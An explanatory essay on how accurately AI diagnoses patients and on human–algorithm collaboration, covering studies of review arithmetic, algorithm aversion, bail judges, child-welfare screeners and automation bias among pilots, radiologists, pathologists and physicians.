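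AI's lead over generalists was largest on the journal puzzles, so the evidence doesn't support the common assumption that experts keep their advantage when a disease is rare. AI may have more trouble with cases that resemble something else. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes one from the MAI-DxO paper. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5, working alone, concentrated on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests for it, and settled on a combination of several causes. The patient, who had once had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit, had scurvy.

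GPT-5 made the mistake that the Dreyfus brothers called tunnel vision, in which an early guess shapes everything that follows. MAI-DxO solved the case by having one model play five doctors, one of whom is assigned to argue against the favoured diagnosis. It linked the gums, the diet and the operation, and ordered a vitamin C test.

Averages also treat all errors alike. In 18 of their training cases, Brodeur and colleagues checked whether o1-preview's first list included the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those dangerous to overlook. It typically listed 92% of them, which was not significantly better than the physicians or GPT-4. The model's written reasoning had received a perfect score on 78 of 80 answers from this set of cases, compared with 28 of 80 for senior physicians. These results don't show that the model was also much safer, though a doctor might reasonably infer that from such well-argued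 answers.

Some errors come from information that never entered the record. Brodeur and colleagues tested only text, so the model could not see how distressed a patient was, and they warn that many test cases are tidier than real ones because clinicians have already selected the important facts. Adam Rodman, a co-author, told Michigan Public that the AI would probably have done worse with the records of a patient who had spent a month in hospital. To check whether poor notes explained the model's poor advice in Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues gave it the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's. Its recommendations about tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have taken the plan further from the physician's, so missing information explained only part of the problem.

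A system can also become less reliable simply because its patients change. Suppose a program flags 90% of feverish patients who have malaria and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. In the Nigerian study, which took place in the dry season, about 2.6% of the patients had malaria. Out of 1,000 such patients, the program would correctly flag 23 and wrongly flag 97, so four out of five flags would be wrong. If 30% had malaria in the rainy season, it would correctly flag 270 and wrongly flag 70, so four out of five flags would be right. Advice to order fewer malaria tests was sensible during the study but could be dangerous a few months later. Agweyu and colleagues raise a similar concern about language models in general, which learn mostly from the health systems of rich countries.

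A test that counts only correct answers doesn't measure how often a system gives a wrong answer instead of saying that it doesn't know. Suppose two systems each diagnose 80 of 100 patients correctly. For the other 20, one always names a wrong disease, while the other does so for 5 patients and says that it doesn't know for 15. A doctor who always deferred would make 20 errors with the first system. With the second she would make 5 and have 15 patients left to diagnose herself. Most of the comparisons with physicians would give both systems the same score. On the scale that Brodeur and colleagues used for the journal puzzles and emergency records, a list of diagnoses gets full marks if it contains the correct one, whatever else is on it.

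An average score also hides how consistent a system is. A system that scores 80% on 100 cases might always be right about the same 80 and wrong about the other 20, or it might have an 80% chance of being right about any case each time someone asks. If a doctor asked the erratic system three times about each case, all three answers would be right in only 51% of cases, but at least two would be right in 90%, so she could benefit from asking again. Asking the consistent system again would be useless, and the repeated answer might give her false confidence. Her hospital would do better to find out which 20 cases it gets wrong.

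Brodeur and colleagues found that models' estimates of how likely a disease was before and after a test varied much less than those of 553 practitioners in an earlier study. This fits Kahneman's argument about noise, but it doesn't show that a model will give the same diagnosis twice. The researchers asked o1-preview only once about each of the six diagnostic cases on which it scored 97%. A hospital could easily check a system's consistency by giving it the same cases several times, with the facts reworded or reordered, before letting doctors rely on a single answer.

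## Whether experts know when to overrule the system

Paul Meehl, whose book began the case for formulas, also described the best reason for overruling one. Suppose a formula based on a man's past habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. A friend who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home.

She can safely overrule the formula because the man has never had a broken leg before, so the formula doesn't account for it, and because the effect is so strong that she can predict it without statistics. Lange's rule allows this kind of exception.

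Almost every case has something special about it, and people mistake ordinary details for broken legs. Suppose the friend hears only that the man is tired after work, as he was on many of the past evenings that produced the 90% figure. Say he was tired on 30 of 100 evenings and went to the cinema on 24 of those, and that he went on 66 of the other 70. Being tired makes him less likely to go (80% instead of 94%), but if the friend predicts that he will stay in whenever he is tired, she will be wrong on 24 evenings. She will also be wrong on the 4 evenings when he was rested and stayed in, for a total of 28 errors, compared with the formula's 10.

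A true, relevant fact that the formula omits is a good reason to overrule it only if the fact is strong enough to make the opposite outcome more likely than the predicted one.

### When a review pays

A person who reviews a system's answers has to correct its errors without overruling it when it is right. Suppose the system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and the reviewer corrects 5 of its 10 errors but changes 9 of its 90 right answers to wrong ones. That leaves 90 + 5 − 9 = 86 right answers, four fewer than without the reviewer, even though she caught half of the errors and kept nine-tenths of the right answers.

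Let *p* be the system's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that she spoils. In an average case she gains *c* × (1 − *p*) and loses *s* × *p*. Her review therefore improves accuracy only if

*c* / *s* > *p* / (1 − *p*).

For a system that is right 90% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. The share of errors she corrects must therefore be more than nine times the share of right answers she spoils for her overrides to improve accuracy. She corrects 50% of the errors and spoils 10% of the right answers, a ratio of only 5.

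| System's accuracy | Ratio she has to beat | If she corrects half of the errors, she must spoil fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 33% of right answers |
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

With the same ratio of 5, she would improve an 80% system and make a 90% system worse.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that the system's errors are missed tumours, that hers are needless tests, and that a missed tumour does twice as much harm. Her 5 corrections now prevent 10 units of harm and her 9 spoiled answers cause 9, so the same review does slightly more good than harm. In general, if an uncorrected error does *w* times as much harm as a spoiled answer, the ratio she has to beat is *p* / (1 − *p*) divided by *w*, which here is 4.5. Many doctors would say that a missed tumour is far more than twice as bad as a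 needless test, which would make the review clearly worthwhile. But if she mostly dismisses true alarms, her spoiled answers do more harm than the errors she corrects, and the weighting counts against her.

### Experiments on people working with AI

Emanuel and his co-authors rest much of their case against human review on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did alone and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person received the AI's input and then made the final decision.

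People did better with AI than without it by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain. But people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, letting people make the final decision lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research group, which used the same design, participant pool and level of AI accuracy for both.

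| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks, so to improve on it, people had to be more than about 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. On the hotel reviews, they spoiled 4 more answers per 100 than they corrected. On the birds, they corrected 17 more per 100 than they spoiled, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors.

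Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI's answer over their own. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the two tasks well. Someone who knows birds can see when the AI has the wrong species. People who score 55% on hotel reviews are barely better than chance, so they have little to go on when they disagree with the AI. If their mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, at least one of them would be right about 88 reviews in 100, but nobody could tell which one to believe when they disagreed.

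Showing people the AI's confidence level or an explanation of its answer made no detectable difference on average, which is disappointing for designers who hope that better displays will make people better reviewers.

The meta-analysis is a limited guide to hospitals and courts. The participants included doctors but also students and people recruited online, and researchers chose tasks that were convenient to study. Results varied enormously between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only part of the variation. The experiments also predate most current language models. Newer models are more accurate, which makes the reviewer's job harder, as the arithmetic above shows.

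The JAMA article's other main source is a 2025 review by Liu and others of 52 clinical studies. According to Medical Economics, the review found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. This finding is weaker than the JAMA article's claim that physicians make the results worse. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which also summarises the review, adds that AI generally helped clinicians, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians also did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

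Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for language models in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*. In studies that also tested AI alone, clinicians using AI did not always outperform it, though Wang and colleagues call the evidence highly uncertain. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a survey of 140 studies published up to October 2025, reports that most found benefits from collaboration. Both findings can be true if many of those benefits are improvements over a doctor working without AI. A hospital that would never let AI work alone can reasonably be satisfied with such an improvement, but cannot use it to judge whether the doctor's review is worth having.

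Doctors know things that the models don't. ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses* describes research that combined physicians' diagnoses with those of five language models on more than 2,100 cases. The combinations were more accurate than either the doctors or the models alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes. A doctor's opinion can therefore add accuracy even where the AI is good, but she may not be able to tell which of her disagreements with it would improve the diagnosis.

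### Algorithm aversion

One explanation for the losses is that people reject good advice because they distrust algorithms. According to Medical Economics' summary of the JAMA article, about 75% of studies on the subject have found such aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the experiments that gave the phenomenon its name. In one, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They received real information about past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and had to predict how each had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

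Some participants made 15 practice predictions and saw how far off they were. Others saw the model's results, a third group saw both, and a control group saw neither. Then everyone chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more applicants.

The model was the better choice for every group. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' actual ranks, compared with 0.16 for the participants' predictions. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than they did.

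The model's advantage in that task may have been hard to see, since its predictions were off by 23 percentile points on average and the participants' by 27. So Dietvorst and colleagues tried an easier task, in which people ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Here the participants' errors were almost twice as large as the model's. People who had seen the model perform were still less likely to choose it, both in an experiment with 410 participants and in a repetition with 1,036. The same happened in another experiment, where people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, so the effect isn't only pride in one's own judgment.

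Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing it make fairly small mistakes, but they didn't consistently lose confidence in a person after seeing that person make larger ones. Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because the researchers had described it as sophisticated and built by "thoughtful analysts", so participants may have expected it to be nearly perfect. It was less reasonable to then bet on a person who had done worse.

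Dietvorst has since offered another interpretation. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes his research with Soaham Bharti, in which people seemed to care a great deal about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one, but much less about the difference between a bad forecast and a terrible one. Suppose a formula always misses by 5, while a person is exactly right half of the time and misses by 14 the other half. The person's average error is larger, at 7, but anyone who wants a chance of being exactly right will prefer the person. On this view, people reject algorithms because they are gambling on a perfect answer, not because they dislike algorithms. That gamble works poorly in tasks where nobody can be exactly right very often.

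These participants weren't experts, and they had no stake in the applicants. Their aversion also depended on experience, since those who had not seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in human predictions. Other psychologists have since found the opposite effect, with people giving advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. People may therefore trust a new system too much at first and too little after its first obvious mistake.

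Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing only small changes limits how much people can worsen a forecast.

### Bail judges

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A simple points system gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention.

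The judges overruled 18% of the recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants the system recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the system at her own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared how many of those 80 missed court or were arrested again with how many would have done so if she had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. This is a fairer test than counting the overrulings that turned out badly, because a judge who is more lenient than the system's designers would release some defendants against its advice even if she ranked defendants' risk the same way.

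There is no record of whether jailed defendants would have missed a court date if released. To get around this, the researchers relied on the fact that the court assigned cases almost at random among the judges on a given shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and the researchers used their results to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released everyone below it.

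At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the system's would have, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the system, and nearly 70% overruled it no more accurately than if they had chosen cases at random. But about 10%, or roughly six judges, did better than the system.

The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which weakens the objection that judges may care about other things. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only new arrests, only violent ones, or only missed court dates. Another objection is that the system's designers built it to predict exactly the outcomes that the study counts. A judge would get no credit for detaining a dangerous person whom the police would never have caught.

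The study also mostly tests how well judges decide from a written report, rather than from meeting the defendant. They generally made up their minds before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and took place by video. The report contained the facts behind the score and some that the score ignored, such as the defendant's housing, details of the charges, and an official's warning of mental illness or a threat to a witness. A judge who spent half an hour with each defendant might do better, but she might also find more mistaken reasons to overrule the score.

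Judges also have reasons to follow or overrule a system that have little to do with accuracy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to detain high-risk defendants as the system advised. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct hardly changed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by Albright, compared bail decisions made with and without an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Albright thinks recommendations change how risky a decision is for the judge. For example, if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge may benefit from being able to say that the system advised release.

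### Child-welfare screeners

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records, such as those of earlier welfare cases and criminal justice contacts. If a child scores 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

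The county later discovered that a technical fault had produced wrong scores. In many cases, the database had returned zeros instead of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident to study what trained staff do when a system they normally use is wrong. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen. Their set of 11,802 reports also included some from before the software arrived.

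After the software arrived, the screeners still investigated about 45% of reports, but they chose more high-scoring families and fewer low-scoring ones. But they did not follow the scores blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. When the correct score would have made investigation the default, the displayed score made little difference to how likely they were to investigate.

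Social workers largely agreed with them after visiting the families. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, but for only 15% of the others.

The screeners were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports labeled "mandatory" and 57% of those labeled "mandatory" by mistake. This may reflect caution about children's safety as well as deference, and screeners needed a supervisor's signature to skip an investigation.

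These results are more encouraging than those on bail, but they concern a different question. De-Arteaga and colleagues count a displayed score as wrong if it differs from what the software should have calculated. Their study therefore shows that screeners could make up for a broken version of the system, but not that they could improve on a working one, which most of the bail judges failed to do. The screeners may also have done so without noticing any fault. A screener who heard an alarming call and found a long family history in the records had good reason to investigate, whatever the score was.

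She could do this because she had the call and the original records as well as the score, and because she had learned to read those records before the software existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job with the score on the screen will be able to do the same, but they can't tell from their data. They also point out that the software showed no reasons for its scores. A list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the fault, or it might have led screeners to think they didn't need to open the records.

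People who can overrule a system don't always do so when it goes wrong. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool that advised immigration officers on whether to detain people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release. Officers overruled its advice to detain only slightly more often, and their supervisors partly offset this by reversing more of the officers' decisions to release. The change was a deliberate policy rather than a fault, so the officers may have understood that the agency wanted more detention. Still, the case shows that a right to overrule gives little protection when superiors don't want it used.

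### What good reviewers do differently

The bail study offers the closest look at what separates people who improve on a system's decisions from people who make them worse. The one clear difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The two groups had spent a similar number of years on the job and were alike in demographics and political affiliation. They also overruled the system about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

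Angelova and colleagues then ran a test much like Goldberg's. They built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the facts that the scoring system used. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as most of Goldberg's clinicians had, which suggests that whatever else they considered mainly added noise. The better judges did better than their model, so they were getting something useful from facts that the system ignored.

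The better judges seem to have chosen those facts well. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug or alcohol problems and money when setting bail, while the weaker judges said they gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which barely predicts misconduct, and too little to the official warnings in the report, which predict it better. They also overreacted when somebody on release in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime. They became much more likely to detain other defendants with low scores, which did not reduce misconduct.

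An address in another state is a good example of a false broken leg. A judge can easily imagine how it might lead someone to miss a court date, and the system leaves it out, so she will feel that she is adding useful information when she uses it.

Radiologists may also depend on facts that the system lacks. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and others in which AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless they received information about the patient's background. In other studies that Angelova and colleagues cite, managers who often overruled a hiring algorithm ended up with worse employees, and most of the departures doctors made from the guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. Perhaps they know when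 the guidelines don't apply to them, although confidence could produce the same pattern.

The researchers could estimate how many judges did better than the system, but their figures for individual judges were too imprecise to identify those judges reliably. The average judge handled about 610 cases and overruled about 110 recommendations, a longer record than many doctors will have with any one version of a system. An employer that wants to measure its staff more quickly could plant known errors among the system's answers, as researchers on automation bias do.

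A court could also evaluate the reasons for overruling the score rather than the individual judges. It could require judges to name the fact that the score left out, then check which facts led to better decisions across all 62 judges and almost 7,000 overrulings. If judges who cited an out-of-state address were usually wrong, the court could tell all judges to stop overruling the score for that reason. However, it would have direct evidence on only about half of the overrulings, because it can't observe what defendants detained against the system's advice would have done if released.

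## What studies of automation bias have found

Most of the bail judges made worse decisions by overruling a system. Psychologists who studied pilots in the 1990s worried about the opposite failure, following a system despite having evidence against it. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named this automation bias. In their account, people treat an automated cue as a shortcut and stop looking for other information.

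In one experiment, airline pilots flew a simulator that falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, even though the other instruments showed it was healthy. When asked, they agreed that such a message wasn't enough to be sure of a fire. Many later remembered further signs of fire that the simulator had never shown.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured the effect in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* They gave 80 students a simplified flying task, which included watching gauges and responding when a reading went out of range. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

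Students with the aid missed 41% of the few events it failed to report, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. On a few other events, the aid made a recommendation that conflicted with the gauges, and the students followed it 65% of the time. The unaided students had no recommendation to follow, so they couldn't make this kind of error.

The difference between 41% and 3% is large, and the students with the aid had the same gauges as those without it. But these figures cover only the events on which the aid failed, so we can't tell from them whether someone is better off with such an aid over a whole flight. Nearly all later experiments on automation bias have the same problem.

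### Complacency and bias

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explained these errors by what people pay attention to. They distinguished automation bias from complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system. Complacency appears mainly when someone has several things to do at once, and the automated task loses out to the ones she has to do by hand. It develops roughly like this:

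1. The system works well, so each time the operator checks it, she finds nothing wrong.
2. She checks less often, especially when she is busy.
3. Because she checks less, she misses small failures that might have made her more careful.
4. When the system fails badly, she isn't looking at the information that would reveal it.

Researchers measure complacency by how often people look at the raw information and how well they catch failures compared with people doing the task by hand. They measure automation bias by the decisions people make. An operator can be complacent for years without making an error if the system never fails. She can also look at every relevant instrument and still follow bad advice because she doesn't take in the readings. Telling people to check more often would help with complacency, but it wouldn't help someone who checked and didn't notice that the readings contradicted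 the advice.

Calling an operator complacent makes sense only if she checked the system less than a sensible person would have, given how often it fails and how much harm a failure does. If a gauge fails once in 10,000 readings and she has other work, she is right to look at it only occasionally, even though she will eventually miss a failure. The right amount of checking is hard to determine, and few experiments work it out.

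Automation bias can occur even without competing tasks. The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing test missed dangerous drugs far more often when the software failed to flag them, although prescribing was their only job. Looking up each drug in a reference takes effort, and the students seem to have skipped it because the software gave no warning.

### Radiologists and wrong ratings

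*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first 10 were correct, to encourage the radiologists to trust the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

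| Radiologists | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI was right, so a hospital that audited only those cases would conclude that beginners using the software were as good as veterans. The veterans were more accurate when the AI was wrong, but they still got more than half of those images wrong.

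These drops of 37 to 60 percentage points combine the harm from wrong ratings with any help from correct ones, and the experiment had no readings without AI to separate the two. If inexperienced radiologists would have got 70% right on their own, for example, wrong ratings lowered their accuracy by about 50 points and correct ones raised it by about 10. The wrong ratings may also have fallen on harder images. But it is hard to believe that harder images alone explain why radiologists who were right about four-fifths of one set of mammograms were right about only a fifth of the other.

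### Pathologists and a real algorithm

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a much lower rate among pathology specialists, partly because they measured something different. Their 28 participants, nearly all practising pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they did it again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working program that made its own errors. It was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

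Laboratories use this percentage to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. One common method needs 25%, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. The specialists made 560 estimates with the AI. In 67 of them, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold from the side they had chosen two weeks earlier. Of these changes, 29 were from wrong to right and 38 were from right to wrong.

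Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7%, which matches the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. They divide the 38 cases in which a specialist gave up a right answer after a wrong AI prediction by all 560 estimates. That total includes estimates on which this error was impossible, because the AI was right or the specialist had been wrong to begin with, so the rate is less reassuring than it looks beside the radiologists' results. If the AI was on the wrong side of the line for 5 of the 20 images, for example, the 28 specialists met 140 wrong predictions. If they had first been right in 100 of those cases, they would have given up a right answer in 38% of the cases where they could have done so.

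However, some of the 38 changes probably had nothing to do with the AI. Experts can judge the same case differently on different occasions, and a small shift is enough to move an estimate of 24% across the threshold. A group that made both estimates without AI would have shown how many changes to expect from inconsistency alone.

The AI made the specialists' estimates more accurate on average, even though it changed more answers from right to wrong at the 25% cutoff than from wrong to right. Without a time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Both results are possible because an estimate can improve a lot, from 80% to 60%, without crossing the cutoff, while a small change for the worse, from 24% to 27%, crosses it.

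Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the AI's number pulled the specialists towards it. The usual method treats a final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × advice.

If the weight *w* is 0, the specialist ignores the AI's advice, and if it is 1, she adopts it completely. In this study, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the specialist's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. A specialist who correctly estimated 20% and then saw the AI's estimate of 40% would revise hers to about 29%, high enough for her to send an unsuitable sample for testing.

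Rosbach and colleagues call this pull an anchoring bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the first number one sees. But a positive weight shows only that the advice had some influence. They note that moving about halfway towards an independent, well-meant opinion is generally sensible, and that people usually move only about 30% of the way. By that standard, the specialists used the AI quite well on average. Their mistake was failing to tell its good estimates from its bad ones well enough to disregard the bad ones, although these did influence them less.

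### The trial of AI-trained physicians

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on automation bias with a language model, in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as the usual references. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, while the other half saw a set in which the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases.

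In *When you work with intelligent machines*, Bihorac (2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS, which is fatal, and supported this with electrical muscle test results that did not appear in the case.

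Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the plan registered before the trial, gives physicians points for up to three plausible diagnoses, findings that support or oppose them, the best single diagnosis and sensible next steps. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. For the best single diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

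The difference between 84.9 and 73.3 is 11.6 points, but the trial's headline result is 14.0 points, with a plausible range from about 8 to 20. The larger figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups. With only 22 physicians in each, chance can easily put more of the stronger ones in one group. For example, if the group with planted errors would have scored 2.4 points higher than the other group when given the same advice, the raw comparison would understate the harm by 2.4 points, and the corrected difference would be 14.0. An adjustment of this size is common in a small trial, and the conclusion would be the same without it.

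Both figures are averages over all six cases, and only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the drop on the flawed cases must have been twice as large, or about 28 points after adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If only those physicians were affected, they lost about 40 points on each flawed case.

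### Whether the source matters

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would produce this result. Physicians who read a mistaken referral letter, or listened to a confident colleague, might have done just as badly. If the objection is right, "automation bias" is the wrong name for what the trial measured, which was how far bad advice misleads people.

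The trial's design leaves the objection open. Both groups received ChatGPT's recommendations, according to Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's entry in the US register. No group worked without advice or received the same errors from a person.

The invented muscle test makes the objection stronger. A physician who believes the test took place has a good reason to consider ALS, and she could reason soundly from there to the wrong answer. Her mistake is to accept a false fact without checking it against the case. If the AI had instead drawn a bad conclusion from the facts on the page, she would have had everything she needed to see that it was wrong.

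To separate the two explanations, researchers could give another group the same recommendations but say that a senior colleague had written them. A further group would work without advice. Suppose physicians score 60% unaided and 40% with wrong advice attributed to ChatGPT. If they also score 40% when the same advice is attributed to a colleague, the source makes no difference. If they score 55%, then 15 of the 20 points lost with the ChatGPT advice come from believing that a machine had produced it. Both advised groups should also receive some correct advice, since physicians who ignored everything from one source would otherwise appear to be evaluating it carefully.

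Studies can also compare AI advice with a conventional test instead of a person's advice. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians a diagnostic signal about patients with possible urinary infections. They randomly described the signal as either an AI prediction or the result of an ordinary dipstick test, and kept its accuracy the same. This separates trust in AI from trust in diagnostic aids generally.

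An earlier experiment supports the critics. In *Do as AI say*, physicians diagnosed chest X-rays using advice that was sometimes wrong. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the physicians less accurate whichever label it carried. The experiment used only eight cases, and many participants had little experience, so it could have missed a modest difference between the labels. It also tested only the effect of the label. A language model's advice may be more fluent and detailed than a busy colleague's, which could make it more persuasive even if physicians trust AI no more than they trust people.

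Labeling advice as coming from an AI can have some effect. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports an experiment in which all the advice was correct. Physicians rated the advice more highly when they thought an AI had given it, and they were most accurate when the supposed AI had also marked the relevant area on the image. This is a reason to expect better use of good advice as well as worse use of bad advice, but the experiment can't show over-reliance because it included no wrong advice.

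Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are probably right about Qazi's trial. Their objection is weaker for the students who missed 41% of the events when their aid gave no alert, because those students had received no false information and had stopped looking for themselves. Even so, a human partner may have the same effect, since a driver might watch the road less carefully with a passenger who usually points out hazards. The fair comparison would be with students whose human partner was supposed to call out the readings and sometimes didn't.

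The best response for a hospital depends on whether physicians trust machines too much or trust any confident advice too much, though the patient is harmed equally in either case. In the first case, the hospital could teach physicians about the weaknesses of AI. In the second, that teaching might just move their trust to something else, and they would do better to practise checking recommendations against the patient's record.

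### Physicians who saw the evidence against the system

In most of these experiments, people judge each case without finding out whether they were right. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would stop trusting a system if they saw it fail. They recruited physicians online, asked them to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug, and showed them 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as not very sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

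The labels had no effect on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

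| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Drug works (right answer: 50)** | | |
| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51 |
| **Drug doesn't work (right answer: 0)** | | |
| Share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians followed the AI's labels, which produced evidence that seemed to support the labels. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. About 19 patients in the first group would recover, and about 14 in the second. A physician who looked only at these recoveries would think the AI was right, but the difference arose only because she had given the drug to more patients in the first group. To find the mistake, she had to compare the treated patients in one group with those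 in the other.

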